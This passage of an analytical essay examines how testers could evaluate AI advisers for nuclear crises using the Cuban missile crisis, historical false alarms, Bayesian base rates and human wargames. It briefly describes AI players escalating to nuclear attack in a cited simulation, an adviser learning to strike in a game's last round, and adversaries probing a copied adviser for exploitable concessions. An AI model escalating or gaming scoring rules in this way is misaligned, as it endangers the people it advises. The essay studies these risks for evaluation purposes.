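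The blockade is also hard to score, although it actually happened. Bernstein explains in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* that for about 25 years the public did not know Kennedy had secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. At the meeting on 20 October, Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had urged Kennedy to offer those missiles, and Paul Nitze, a Pentagon official, had flatly opposed it. Anyone grading their advice in 1970 would have seen a victory won without a trade and probably sided with Nitze, but would have had good reason to change the grade by 1990, once the deal was known.

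The blockade may not have been the best option either. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised trying secret diplomacy first, since Kennedy could still turn to other measures if it failed. Kennedy never tried it. Even if historians could prove the blockade was better than the air strike, that would not show it was better than Bohlen's plan.

Testers could ask a panel of historians to label the right answer, but the labels would partly reflect the historians' theories. *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (Tetlock and Lebow, 2001) found that experts strongly committed to a general theory of world politics were more likely to reject the idea that events the theory had already explained could easily have turned out differently. An adviser scored against such labels would get credit for advice that fits the panel's theory.

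### Good outcomes and good luck

A crisis can end peacefully even after bad advice. Allison's article in *Foreign Affairs* reports that Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis escalating to war "between 1 in 3 and even". If the true chance was one in three, peace was still more likely than war.

Suppose someone thinks Kennedy's handling of the crisis carried either a 1% risk of war or a one-in-three risk, and considers the two equally likely. The chance of peace was then either 99% or about 67%. After the peaceful ending, that person should raise the probability that the risk was 1% from 50% to about 60%.

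The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks that people draw far too much comfort from crises that end peacefully. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he argues that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is dangerous. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report he co-wrote, describes a series of close calls in which individuals prevented nuclear use, often by disobeying protocol. When disobeying protocol prevented nuclear use, an adviser that had recommended following it would have been wrong, but a tester who scored advice only by whether war broke out would mark that advice as correct.

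Several of the most dangerous moments in 1962 had little to do with the choice between the blockade and the strike. Bernstein lists an American reconnaissance plane that strayed into Soviet airspace and a missile test in California that Soviet agents might have mistaken for the start of an attack. Kennedy controlled neither. If either had started a war, many people would have blamed the blockade, and they would have had no better evidence than those who now praise it.

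Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejects the argument from luck. He argues that those in charge of nuclear weapons have, with rare exceptions, been prudent, and that most alleged close calls were not very close. Repeated restraint gives his view some support. If five independent crises had ended peacefully, the undecided person would be about 88% confident that leaders had run a 1% risk each time rather than a one-in-three risk.

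Repeated restraint in nuclear crises could be due to anything the crises had in common, not just good advice. Weiner (2023) notes that the US government's Nuclear Posture Review credits deterrence for a large decline in deaths from war. If deterrence made leaders on both sides cautious, they could have avoided war even with quite poor advice. Even if Tertrais is right that humans have handled nuclear weapons well, it is still unclear which of their advisers deserve the credit.

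### What counts as a good result

So far, outcomes have been scored only on whether war was avoided. Kennedy's advisers also had other goals, and their recommendations on 20 October followed from their goals as a whole.

| Adviser | Main concern | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara | Avoiding escalation to general war | Blockade, then negotiate, accepting the loss of missiles in Turkey and Italy if necessary |
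| Stevenson | Removing the threat without casualties | Blockade, with an early offer to give up missiles in Turkey and the Guantánamo naval base |
| Taylor | Destroying the missiles while pilots could still find them | Air strike within days |
| Douglas Dillon, treasury secretary | Keeping the confidence of Latin American allies | No negotiation over the missiles, and an air strike if the Soviet Union did not remove them |

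An adviser told only to minimise the immediate risk of war might have recommended leaving the missiles alone. Bernstein writes that Kennedy, McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. But Kennedy had publicly said he would not allow them, and he thought doing nothing after that would increase the risks.

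Suppose that giving way carries a 1% risk of war and breaks a commitment, while standing firm carries a 3% risk and keeps it. Standing firm is better only if a war would be less than 50 times as bad as breaking the commitment, and no crisis record shows how many times as bad it would be. People who value commitments highly often do so because they expect a broken one to invite another crisis, which is also a prediction about events that may never happen.

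Limiting damage can also conflict with preventing war. If war seems likely, destroying some of the enemy's missiles first could save lives, but preparing to do so might make the war more likely. Johnson (2022), in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, observes that some specialists implicitly accept limited nuclear use, while others consider any nuclear detonation unacceptable. One expert might therefore mark a recommendation for a single small strike as a reasonable option, and another might mark it as an automatic failure.

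### Adversaries who know about the adviser

The reweighting formula assumes that the same action in the same situation keeps producing the same range of results. This is reasonable for film recommendations, since viewers rarely try to outwit the software. It is less reasonable in a nuclear crisis, because a rival government has every reason to study how its opponent makes decisions and may then respond differently to the same action.

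In 1962 the likely success of an air strike depended partly on what Soviet commanders expected. Taylor told Kennedy that Soviet bombers were standing in the open on two Cuban airfields, and the only explanation he could think of was that nobody there expected an American attack. According to McCone's *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense*, Taylor and McNamara said the next day that any warning would very possibly lead the Soviet forces to move their missiles to unknown locations. If Khrushchev had known that Kennedy was relying on an adviser that usually recommended early strikes, he might have hidden the bombers and missiles from the start, or never sent them.

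An adversary that obtained a copy of an adviser, or guessed which commercial model it was built on, could run it through thousands of imaginary crises. The adversary might find which threats led the adviser to recommend concessions, and then make those threats. Past crises would not reveal this weakness, because nobody in them was bargaining against that adviser. Rivals have always studied human leaders too, but they cannot replay a leader's decisions a thousand times before a crisis begins. Keeping the adviser secret would reduce the problem.

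### Advice that testers can still mark wrong

Some advice is still worse than other advice. Testers can often show that a recommendation rests on a false statement or a mistake in reasoning, even when they cannot say what the leader should have done.

At the meeting on 21 October, Taylor told Kennedy that the best the air force could offer was to destroy 90% of the known missiles. But Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* add that the known missiles were probably no more than 60% of the total. A strike would therefore have destroyed at most 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the missiles on the island. Officials assumed there were about 48 missiles and had located about 30, so even a strike that went as well as Taylor hoped would have left about 21. McCone's record of the meeting mentions only a "90 per cent probability" in connection with destroying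 all the missiles. An adviser that summarised this as a 90% chance of removing the threat would be wrong, whatever Khrushchev did next.

Omissions are sometimes just as easy to find. Kennedy once compared the Soviet deployment to the United States putting missiles in Turkey, apparently forgetting that it had already done so. According to Bernstein, nobody in the group suggested that Khrushchev might be trying to protect Cuba from an American attack, although a well-publicised statement from Moscow in September had stressed the Soviet commitment to defend it. A tester in October 1962 could have caught both omissions without knowing how the crisis would end.

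Testers can also score forecasts about the option the leader chose. On 20 October McNamara cited an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would not use force to push its ships through a blockade. Within a week, ships carrying missiles had turned back, so that forecast was right. Taylor's judgement that attacking the missiles was less risky than leaving them in place was at least as important to Kennedy's decision, but nobody has been able to score it because Kennedy chose the blockade instead.

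## What false alarms and near misses can test

False alarms are one kind of near miss, an event that could have led to nuclear use but did not. When a warning system reports incoming missiles and none arrive, people soon know there was no attack. Testers can feed the data from that false alarm to new software and check whether it concludes there was no attack.

The most detailed public records are American. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), describes how the US system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command in Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to other command posts, including those of the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and one type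 of radar also sent their data directly to those posts.

### Four alarms and their answers

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's display showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo that William Odom, a White House aide, forwarded later that month (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). A simulated attack had entered the live display. But the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed the mismatch within a minute and ruled out an attack in under six.

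People usually blame a training tape for the false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes, officers concluded that the data were wrong because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent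 out NORAD's messages. NORAD constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to check that the lines worked, and the chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Three days later, engineers ran the system in the same configuration and got another false warning.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He later said he didn't expect the United States to start a war with only five missiles and didn't trust the new system. Ground radars picked up nothing. The satellite had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

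On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin through the briefcase he would have used to authorise a nuclear strike. After a few minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

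Some of these checks would work better than others in a different case. Comparing the display with the sensors was a sound check in both 1979 and 1980. Petrov's main reason for judging the 1983 warning false was his belief that an American first strike would involve many more than five missiles. An adviser that learned from him to dismiss warnings of five missiles would also dismiss a real attack of that size aimed at a few command centres.

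A program that always answered "no attack" would be right in all four cases, much as one that always predicted peace would be right about past crises. Testers can use false alarms to measure how often software reports an attack that isn't there, but not how often it would miss a real one. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who handled the stray data well in June 1980 could have recognised a real attack that began in the middle of it, which testers can't determine from any past case.

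Knowing there was no attack also doesn't settle what the officers should have done. Hart and Goldwater thought SAC was prudent to start the engines, because bombers have only minutes to escape and starting an engine commits nobody to a strike. SAC nevertheless changed its instructions afterwards so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A tester can fairly mark an adviser wrong for reporting an attack on 3 June, but to mark it wrong for recommending that crews start the engines, the tester would have to judge how dangerous it is to alert bombers.

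### Warning conferences and real launches

The famous alarms are a small part of the data. When US sensors picked up something that needed evaluating, officers at the command posts held a conference call known as a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thought there might be a threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would bring in the president. Hart and Goldwater published the total numbers of these conferences over 18 months.

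| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held the routine calls, for example, when something other than a rocket motor gave off similar heat, or when they had moved or adjusted a sensor. Sources disagree even about the short list of threat assessment conferences. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, lists the repeat alarm of 6 June 1980 as a fifth. According to *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memo written that day, the alarm stayed below that level.

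Two of the four conferences that everyone counts involved real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. It was tracking an old rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom, who was on the call, wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that the duty officer considered raising the alarm further. The officer decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" with four or five minutes left. NORAD probably meant that the radar was working properly, which it was. An adviser that took the phrase to mean an attack was probable would have made a serious mistake.

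In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles near the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the possible path of one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The correct answer in this case was that a nuclear-armed state had launched real missiles but was not attacking.

Missile tests and space launches provide plenty of real launch data. In the late 1980s the US warning centre received data on up to 600 launches a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*. American satellites also detected real attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles with conventional warheads, but no sensor has ever recorded a nuclear missile attack.

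### How often an alarm would be right

Because real attacks are so rare, even a very accurate warning system would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose that one in a million ambiguous events is a real attack. The system detects 99.9% of attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 other events. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is right is

P(attack | alarm) = d × b / [d × b + f × (1 − b)]

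where b is the share of events that are real attacks (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In a million events there would be one real attack, which the system would almost certainly report, and about 100 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be right about 1% of the time.

Checking a second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If both sensors are equally accurate and the system raises an alarm only when both indicate an attack, the false-alarm rate f falls to one in 100 million and the chance that an alarm is right rises to 99%. This is why the missing second radar mattered in October 1979. Two displays fed by one faulty computer don't provide this benefit, because they share the computer's errors.

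Peacetime data can properly supply only one of the three numbers, the false-alarm rate f, and even that takes a lot of data. If n events pass without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so testers would need about 30,000 such events to show that f is below one in 10,000. At the pace of 1979 and early 1980, collecting them would take about 12 years if every missile display conference counts as an event, and about 300 years if only the possible threats count. Testers could go faster by running new software on stored sensor data, if the military kept it. But Hart and Goldwater found that nobody had kept records of false data produced by faulty computers before June 1980, although NORAD thought it happened two or three times a year.

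Test launches measure d only partly, because conditions in a real attack would be much worse. Nobody can measure b, so the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, and b would rise in a crisis. The table shows how much b matters, again using invented numbers, with detection held at 99.9%.

| Situation | Events that are real attacks | Other events that raise an alarm | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
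| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Crisis in which attack is more likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |
| Crisis in which false alarms are also more likely | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9% |

False alarms are likely to be more common in a crisis, because both sides may be moving forces, holding exercises and jamming sensors, which produces more unusual signals. One side's alarm can also cause the other's. In 1980 journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to take off, raise their own alert level and start a chain reaction. The National Security Archive reports that one official would not rule it out and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

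An adviser that learned in peacetime to treat almost every alarm as false would be right until a real attack became more likely. If its developers instead told it to assume that an attack is likely in any crisis, it might mistake the next false alarm from a faulty chip for a real attack. Past false alarms can't show which assumption is right.

### Whether an AI would have believed the 1979 alarm

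Herbert Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that an AI assigned to combine all early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 training-tape alarm for a real attack. A realistic training tape, he reasons, by definition contains all the sensor data of a real attack. Only someone able to look outside that data could tell that the warning was false. Wright writes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) that operators could not mistake the signs of an all-out attack, and that the alarm did not look like a local glitch.

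Brown's memo suggests that Lin is only partly right. NORAD's display showed a simulated attack while the satellites and radars showed nothing. Software that read only the display would have treated the attack as real, as Lin expects, but software connected directly to the sensors would have received the conflicting data and might have flagged the conflict faster than the officers did. NORAD's computers also automatically sent the same attack to the screens at several command posts. An adviser that treated those screens as separate confirmations would have become more confident without any new evidence.

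Lin's argument fits two lesser-known events from the following March much better. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes how test data twice entered the system as real. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site, not yet in service, classified a simulated target as real. The next day an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia, following a mistaken instruction, put a switch in the wrong position and transmitted test data as real. These errors began at the sensor end, so comparing NORAD's display with the sensor data would not have exposed them. People recognised them immediately because they knew tests were under way. For the second test, the organisers had told everyone involved 72 hours in advance, switched on warning lights and kept a telephone line open.

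To catch both kinds of error, an AI adviser would need separate data from each sensor, the schedule of tests, a record of which computers were connected to test equipment, and notices of foreign launches like the one Norway sent in 1995. Developers could supply all of this to almost any software. But if an adviser discounted warnings during scheduled tests, an enemy that learned the schedule would have a reason to attack during a test.

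Some warnings can't be checked against a second sensor. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, was to signal an imminent Soviet attack with two phone calls one minute apart, each with three short breaths. The calls came in November 1962, after his arrest. According to Chatham House's *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* (2016), Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, relied on his own judgement and did not pass on the warning. An AI adviser would have needed information about the arrest, and would then have had to assess whether Penkovsky had given away the code.

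### Secrecy, retelling and disputes over closeness

Accounts of these alarms agree that they were false but conflict on much else. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) states that American bomber and missile forces were on full alert in November 1979. Smith, in *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality*, an article published by the US military, adds that commanders notified the president and that Soviet forces raised their alert level. But Defense Secretary Brown told President Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft moved and that no US nuclear forces went on higher alert.

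The best-known story about these alarms is also hard to date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, was one minute from calling Carter when an aide phoned to say that the report of a 2,200-missile attack was false. IPS and the National Security Archive's 2012 account place the call in November 1979, while an almost identical article by Kimball (2019) places it at 3 a.m. on 3 June 1980. The June date fits the 2:26 a.m. alarm in Hart and Goldwater's timeline. Sources also disagree about what NORAD concluded in 1979. A National Security Archive headline states that after eight minutes NORAD concluded an attack was under way, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* states that NORAD was by then confident there was none. Brown's account supports the second version. Testers who relied on a popular retelling to recreate the alarm could easily give an adviser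 data that no officer saw.

Secrecy also makes the record incomplete. The public learned only in 2012 of another false alert on 28 May 1980, and its details remain classified. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) published records of other alarms more than 40 years after the events. The Soviet Union and other nuclear states appear to have no public records as detailed as the American conference counts. False reports continued after the 1980 repairs, according to GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, a summary of 1985 testimony.

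Experts also disagree about how close these events came to war. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, compiled 60 incidents that might have threatened to become nuclear war, but declined to rate how close any of them came because historians disagree so much.

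Tertrais looked at 12 technical incidents among his cases and concluded that none came close to nuclear use. The American evidence mostly supports his account of what happened, since officers caught each error several steps before anyone could have ordered a launch. But Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation, officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers, or done something worse. He also thinks that defence officials learned too little, because they blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the fault was in how they had designed parts of the system. Both could be right, since a system can handle errors well in calm conditions and badly in a crisis.

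### The record of a world that survived

The record might also mislead because only survivors can study it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who judge the risk of a catastrophe by how often it has happened will underestimate it if the catastrophe would have left nobody to count it. The paper covers asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, but the argument would also apply to a destructive enough nuclear war.

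If half of 100 worlds like ours had a nuclear war, and only one in ten of those still had historians afterwards, there would be historians on 50 peaceful worlds and five others. They would find a nuclear war in the past of 5 out of 55 worlds, or 9%, when the true figure is 50%. The deadlier the wars, the larger this underestimate. If nine in ten of the worlds with a war still had historians, the figure would be 45 out of 95, or 47%, which is close to the true 50%. Many possible nuclear wars would leave historians somewhere, so the underestimate is probably smaller than it would be for an event that killed everyone.

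Some philosophers think this bias does not exist. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the comparison with survivorship bias, and EA Forum's *Anthropic shadow* lists an earlier critique from 2022. The main objection is that survival is itself evidence about the risk. The assessor who began with an average risk of 50% per crisis, for example, lowered it to 4.5% after 20 crises without a nuclear war. Someone who accepts the anthropic shadow might say that this record should change nothing, because if war kills everyone, any living assessor was bound to see 20 peaceful crises. But if the risk had been high, the assessor would probably not have survived all 20, so counting survival as evidence brings the estimate back to 4.5%. This reply seems right, provided that the 50% was the estimate before taking survival into account.

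The false alarms on record are a biased sample because people caught all of them. The record shows which checks worked, but it contains no error that got past every check. An adviser could pass every historical case and still fail the first time satellites and radars both give false readings and the officers believe them. Even the errors people caught were often ones nobody had planned for. In 1960, for example, a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

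*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991), by James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz, discusses how organisations can learn from events this rare by studying each one in much more detail and by treating near misses and imagined variations on events as extra experience. But a near miss supports two opposite lessons, that disaster nearly happened and that the safeguards worked. Brown mostly drew the second lesson from the November 1979 alert. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, drew something closer to the first, writing that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

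Studying the alarms in detail would give testers many more questions with known answers. They could stop the 1979 alarm after one minute and ask which sensors contradict the display, or show an adviser the random 2s of June 1980 and ask whether the sequence makes sense as an attack. Imagined variations are less useful for scoring. If testers changed the 1979 data so that the satellites and radars also showed an attack, the data could come from a real attack or from a more realistic test, and testers would have no historical answer to score against. They could require only that the adviser admit it can't tell and name a check that would help.

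## What human wargames can stand in for

A wargame is a structured exercise in which players make decisions in an invented conflict. Unlike false alarms and past crises, it can include situations that have never occurred, such as the hour after one nuclear power strikes another. According to *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018), militaries and governments have used wargames since the start of the Cold War to study how leaders might make decisions about nuclear weapons.

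A wargame records the judgment of real people in a situation where almost everything else is made up, including the countries, the weapons and often the enemy's reactions. Panda and Reddie call wargaming "a method for studying human cognition under strategic conditions" and distinguish it from a search for the best strategy. Testers can learn from a game what people did with an adviser's recommendation, but not whether the recommendation would have worked.

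Some players find wargames very lifelike, even though players always know that nobody will die. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had taken part in games designed by the strategist Thomas Schelling. During the Cuban missile crisis, he said that the crisis "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are" (Ludvik 2019, *Article Review 120*).

### One-off games

The 1983 US wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange that devastated the world. Its last message was "May you burn in hell like you are going to burn here." Rautenbach writes in *Play to prevent* (2025) that the game shocked its participants and helped move US policy away from the idea that governments could control nuclear escalation.

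Proud Prophet was a single game, and it ended in a nuclear exchange. If the chance of that outcome with the same scenario and similar players is p, the result rules out only values of p below 5%, by the convention applied earlier to clean records. The game was good evidence that escalation could get out of control, but one game is too few to estimate well how likely that was.

In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) think one-off games are useful for teaching and exploring a problem, but not for showing cause and effect. Without a second game in which only one thing differs, nobody can say what caused the result. They also worry about the umpires, known as the white cell, who decide what the players' orders lead to. Umpires can steer a game, at worst towards the result its sponsor wanted.

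One-off games have sometimes been right. American officials played the Sigma games about Vietnam from 1962 to 1967. According to War on the Rocks, the games repeatedly predicted that bombing would lead to a quagmire, even when the scenario, rules and players changed. This is a rare case where a wargame's predictions could be checked against history, and only because the war then happened. People probably remember Sigma partly because it was right.

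Historians can learn more by pooling one-off games. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly, 2018) studied records of 26 American games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included senior political and military figures. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. They mentioned fear of retaliation in 12 games, the lack of a military need in nine, damage to reputation in eight and ethical objections in only three. The designers of one game had tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and low-risk, but the American team still could not see how using them would deter further attacks.

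Ludvik, who reviewed Pauly's study, finds about a quarter of its classifications of players' reasons debatable. Restraint is also hard to interpret without knowing the scenario, and one game's description is little more than "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, in which NATO did not intervene, it would be unsurprising that nobody used nuclear weapons.

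### Experimental games

Designers build an experimental game to run many times. They randomly assign players to versions that differ in one respect and compare the results. The SIGNAL game, from the University of California, Berkeley, and US national laboratories, tested whether having smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons makes nuclear use more likely.

*Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) describes the SIGNAL wargame, in which three players each run an imaginary country. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, while Orange has none but starts with slightly more resources. In each of five rounds, players mark places where they might act and lay cards face down. Rivals can see whether a card is nuclear, conventional or economic, but not exactly what it does. Players can bargain, threaten and bluff before they play the cards. They score points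 for building infrastructure, controlling resources and keeping their own territory. Fixed rules settle every result, so the game needs no umpires.

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, analysed 425 games with 1,275 players. In 209 games the nuclear powers had only high-yield weapons, and in the other 216 they also had low-yield and electromagnetic-pulse weapons. The odds of nuclear use were 2% higher in the games with the extra weapons, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The data would also fit a one-third fall in the odds or a rise of more than half.

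Their results also show how often players used nuclear weapons at all. In games with only high-yield weapons, the log odds of nuclear use were 0.981, which gives a probability of

1 / (1 + e^−0.981) ≈ 0.73

Players used nuclear weapons in about 73% of these games. Some waited until the last round, when nobody could retaliate. Leaving out that round lowers the figure to about 61%.

Reddie and Goldblum had almost no real events to validate SIGNAL against, so they compared it with a survey in which 208 people advised a leader in similar situations. In the survey, the extra weapons raised the share of people recommending nuclear use from about 33% to 64%. The two methods produced very different answers to the same question, and no real case could show which was closer to the truth.

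Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the International Crisis Wargame with 580 players in 115 teams instead of as individuals. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had stirred up an uprising in a disputed region. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. Others learned that the neighbour had such a weapon against them. A third group faced both conditions, and a fourth faced neither. The teams wrote one plan for this crisis and another for a worse one, in which the neighbour had invaded and was considering a nuclear strike.

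No team chose a nuclear attack in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of those teams had the cyber weapon. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in such weapons was more dangerous than fear of them. In the second scenario, over 30% of the teams without the weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. The comparison of nuclear use is less certain, because 9% is only about ten teams.

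### Players who are not presidents

Some of SIGNAL's players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), a letter to *Science*, questioned whether players who are not current or former senior policymakers are suitable for research on national and international security, according to Reddie and Goldblum. If such players behave differently from real leaders, recruiting more of them only measures the wrong people's behavior more precisely.

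Reddie and Goldblum responded to this objection in their 2023 paper. They found that games with more players who had signs of expertise, such as a job in national security, differed only negligibly from games with fewer. They also cited research that found little evidence of a gap between elites and everyone else.

Their own figures are less reassuring, because the data are consistent with each additional player with a national-security background changing the odds of nuclear use by anything from a decrease of a fifth to an increase of almost half. For high-yield weapons alone, each such player raised the odds of use by about 40%, a statistically significant increase. Pauly's evidence also supports the critics, since the senior players in his games were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s.

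The objection applies most strongly to the rate of nuclear use in a game. A comparison between two versions of a game might still hold for leaders who are more cautious overall, although nobody has shown that it does. Designers also have to decide whether players act alone. In the International Crisis Wargame, one player reported being "overruled and impeached" as head of government for pushing to use nuclear weapons, while players in SIGNAL had no colleagues who could overrule them.

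### The theory inside the rules

In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation funded by the US Air Force, each built a game about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) compares them. Players used nuclear weapons several times in the mathematicians' game. In one round, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player representing the Middle East then occupied them both. Players never used nuclear weapons in the social scientists' game. The article attributes this to the game's greater realism, which it says engaged the players' emotions. That is plausible, but the two games also had different rules.

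| Game | How people played | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| RAND mathematicians | In a highly simplified model | Several times |
| RAND social scientists | In a realistic political scenario | Never |
| SIGNAL | As individuals competing for points | About 73% of games with only high-yield weapons |
| International Crisis Wargame | In teams, with no live opponent | 0% of plans in the first scenario, 9% in the second |

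Differences this large suggest that the rate of nuclear use depends heavily on how designers build a game. Every set of rules includes assumptions about how conflicts escalate. SIGNAL's designers made nuclear weapons cost about as much to use as other military options, because a special penalty might have biased players against using them. That assumption was reasonable for their experiment, but other designers could choose differently. SIGNAL's rules also assume that a conventional attack can fail, while a high-yield nuclear weapon always destroys its target.

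An adviser trained to win SIGNAL might well learn to launch nuclear weapons in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. A high score would show that it had learned the game's rules, but real leaders never know which move will be the last.

Games with umpires have the same problem, because the score measures how well the adviser's recommendations match the umpire's theory of escalation. An adviser that recommends a limited nuclear strike will do well if the umpire believes such a strike makes an enemy back down, but an umpire who expects full retaliation would treat the same recommendation as a disaster.

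The goals that designers set also matter. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis with AI models as the players. Nuclear attacks began only after they told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They add that games push human players towards action more strongly than reality does. *Politically unthinkable* asks why nuclear weapons are used in scenarios but have not been used in war since 1945, and argues that scenarios should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold.

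Models of conventional war are hard to validate even though there are real battles to compare them with. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), a RAND paper, Paul Davis and Donald Blumenthal argued that American combat models rested on too little empirical research. Nuclear games have even less evidence behind them, and many leave out the stage where it is scarcest. In many current simulations, umpires prevent escalation or the exercise stops as soon as nuclear hostilities begin, according to Air University's *Modernizing Nuclear Wargaming, Simulation Realism, and the Lessons Learned Pipeline*, a US Air Force page. An AI adviser could therefore take part in dozens of such games without anyone testing what it would recommend after the first detonation.

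Turning the theory into explicit rules does not necessarily make it easier to check. In the 1980s RAND built an automated wargame in which rule-based programs called "Sams" and "Ivans" made decisions for the United States and the Soviet Union. A 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, as summarised on the Air University page, found that the rules became too opaque for government users to interpret or control. Those users eventually abandoned the wargame as a practical decision-making tool.

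### What a game can show about an adviser

A single game can show that an adviser fails in a plausible case. In the International Crisis Wargame, one team planned to let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons if a cyber attack on the command system succeeded. Other teams proposed automatic launch. If an adviser had drafted such a plan without warning that it could let a cyber attack start a nuclear war, testers would have found a serious fault, even if they didn't know how the enemy would have behaved.

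James Hodges listed several uses for models that nobody can validate in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991). One is to test a plan in a model whose assumptions favour it. If the plan fails even then, it would probably fail in reality too. Testers could do the same with an adviser by giving it accurate intelligence, plenty of time and a cautious enemy. If it still recommended a nuclear strike, they would have good reason to reject the adviser. They would learn much less from a good result under such easy conditions.

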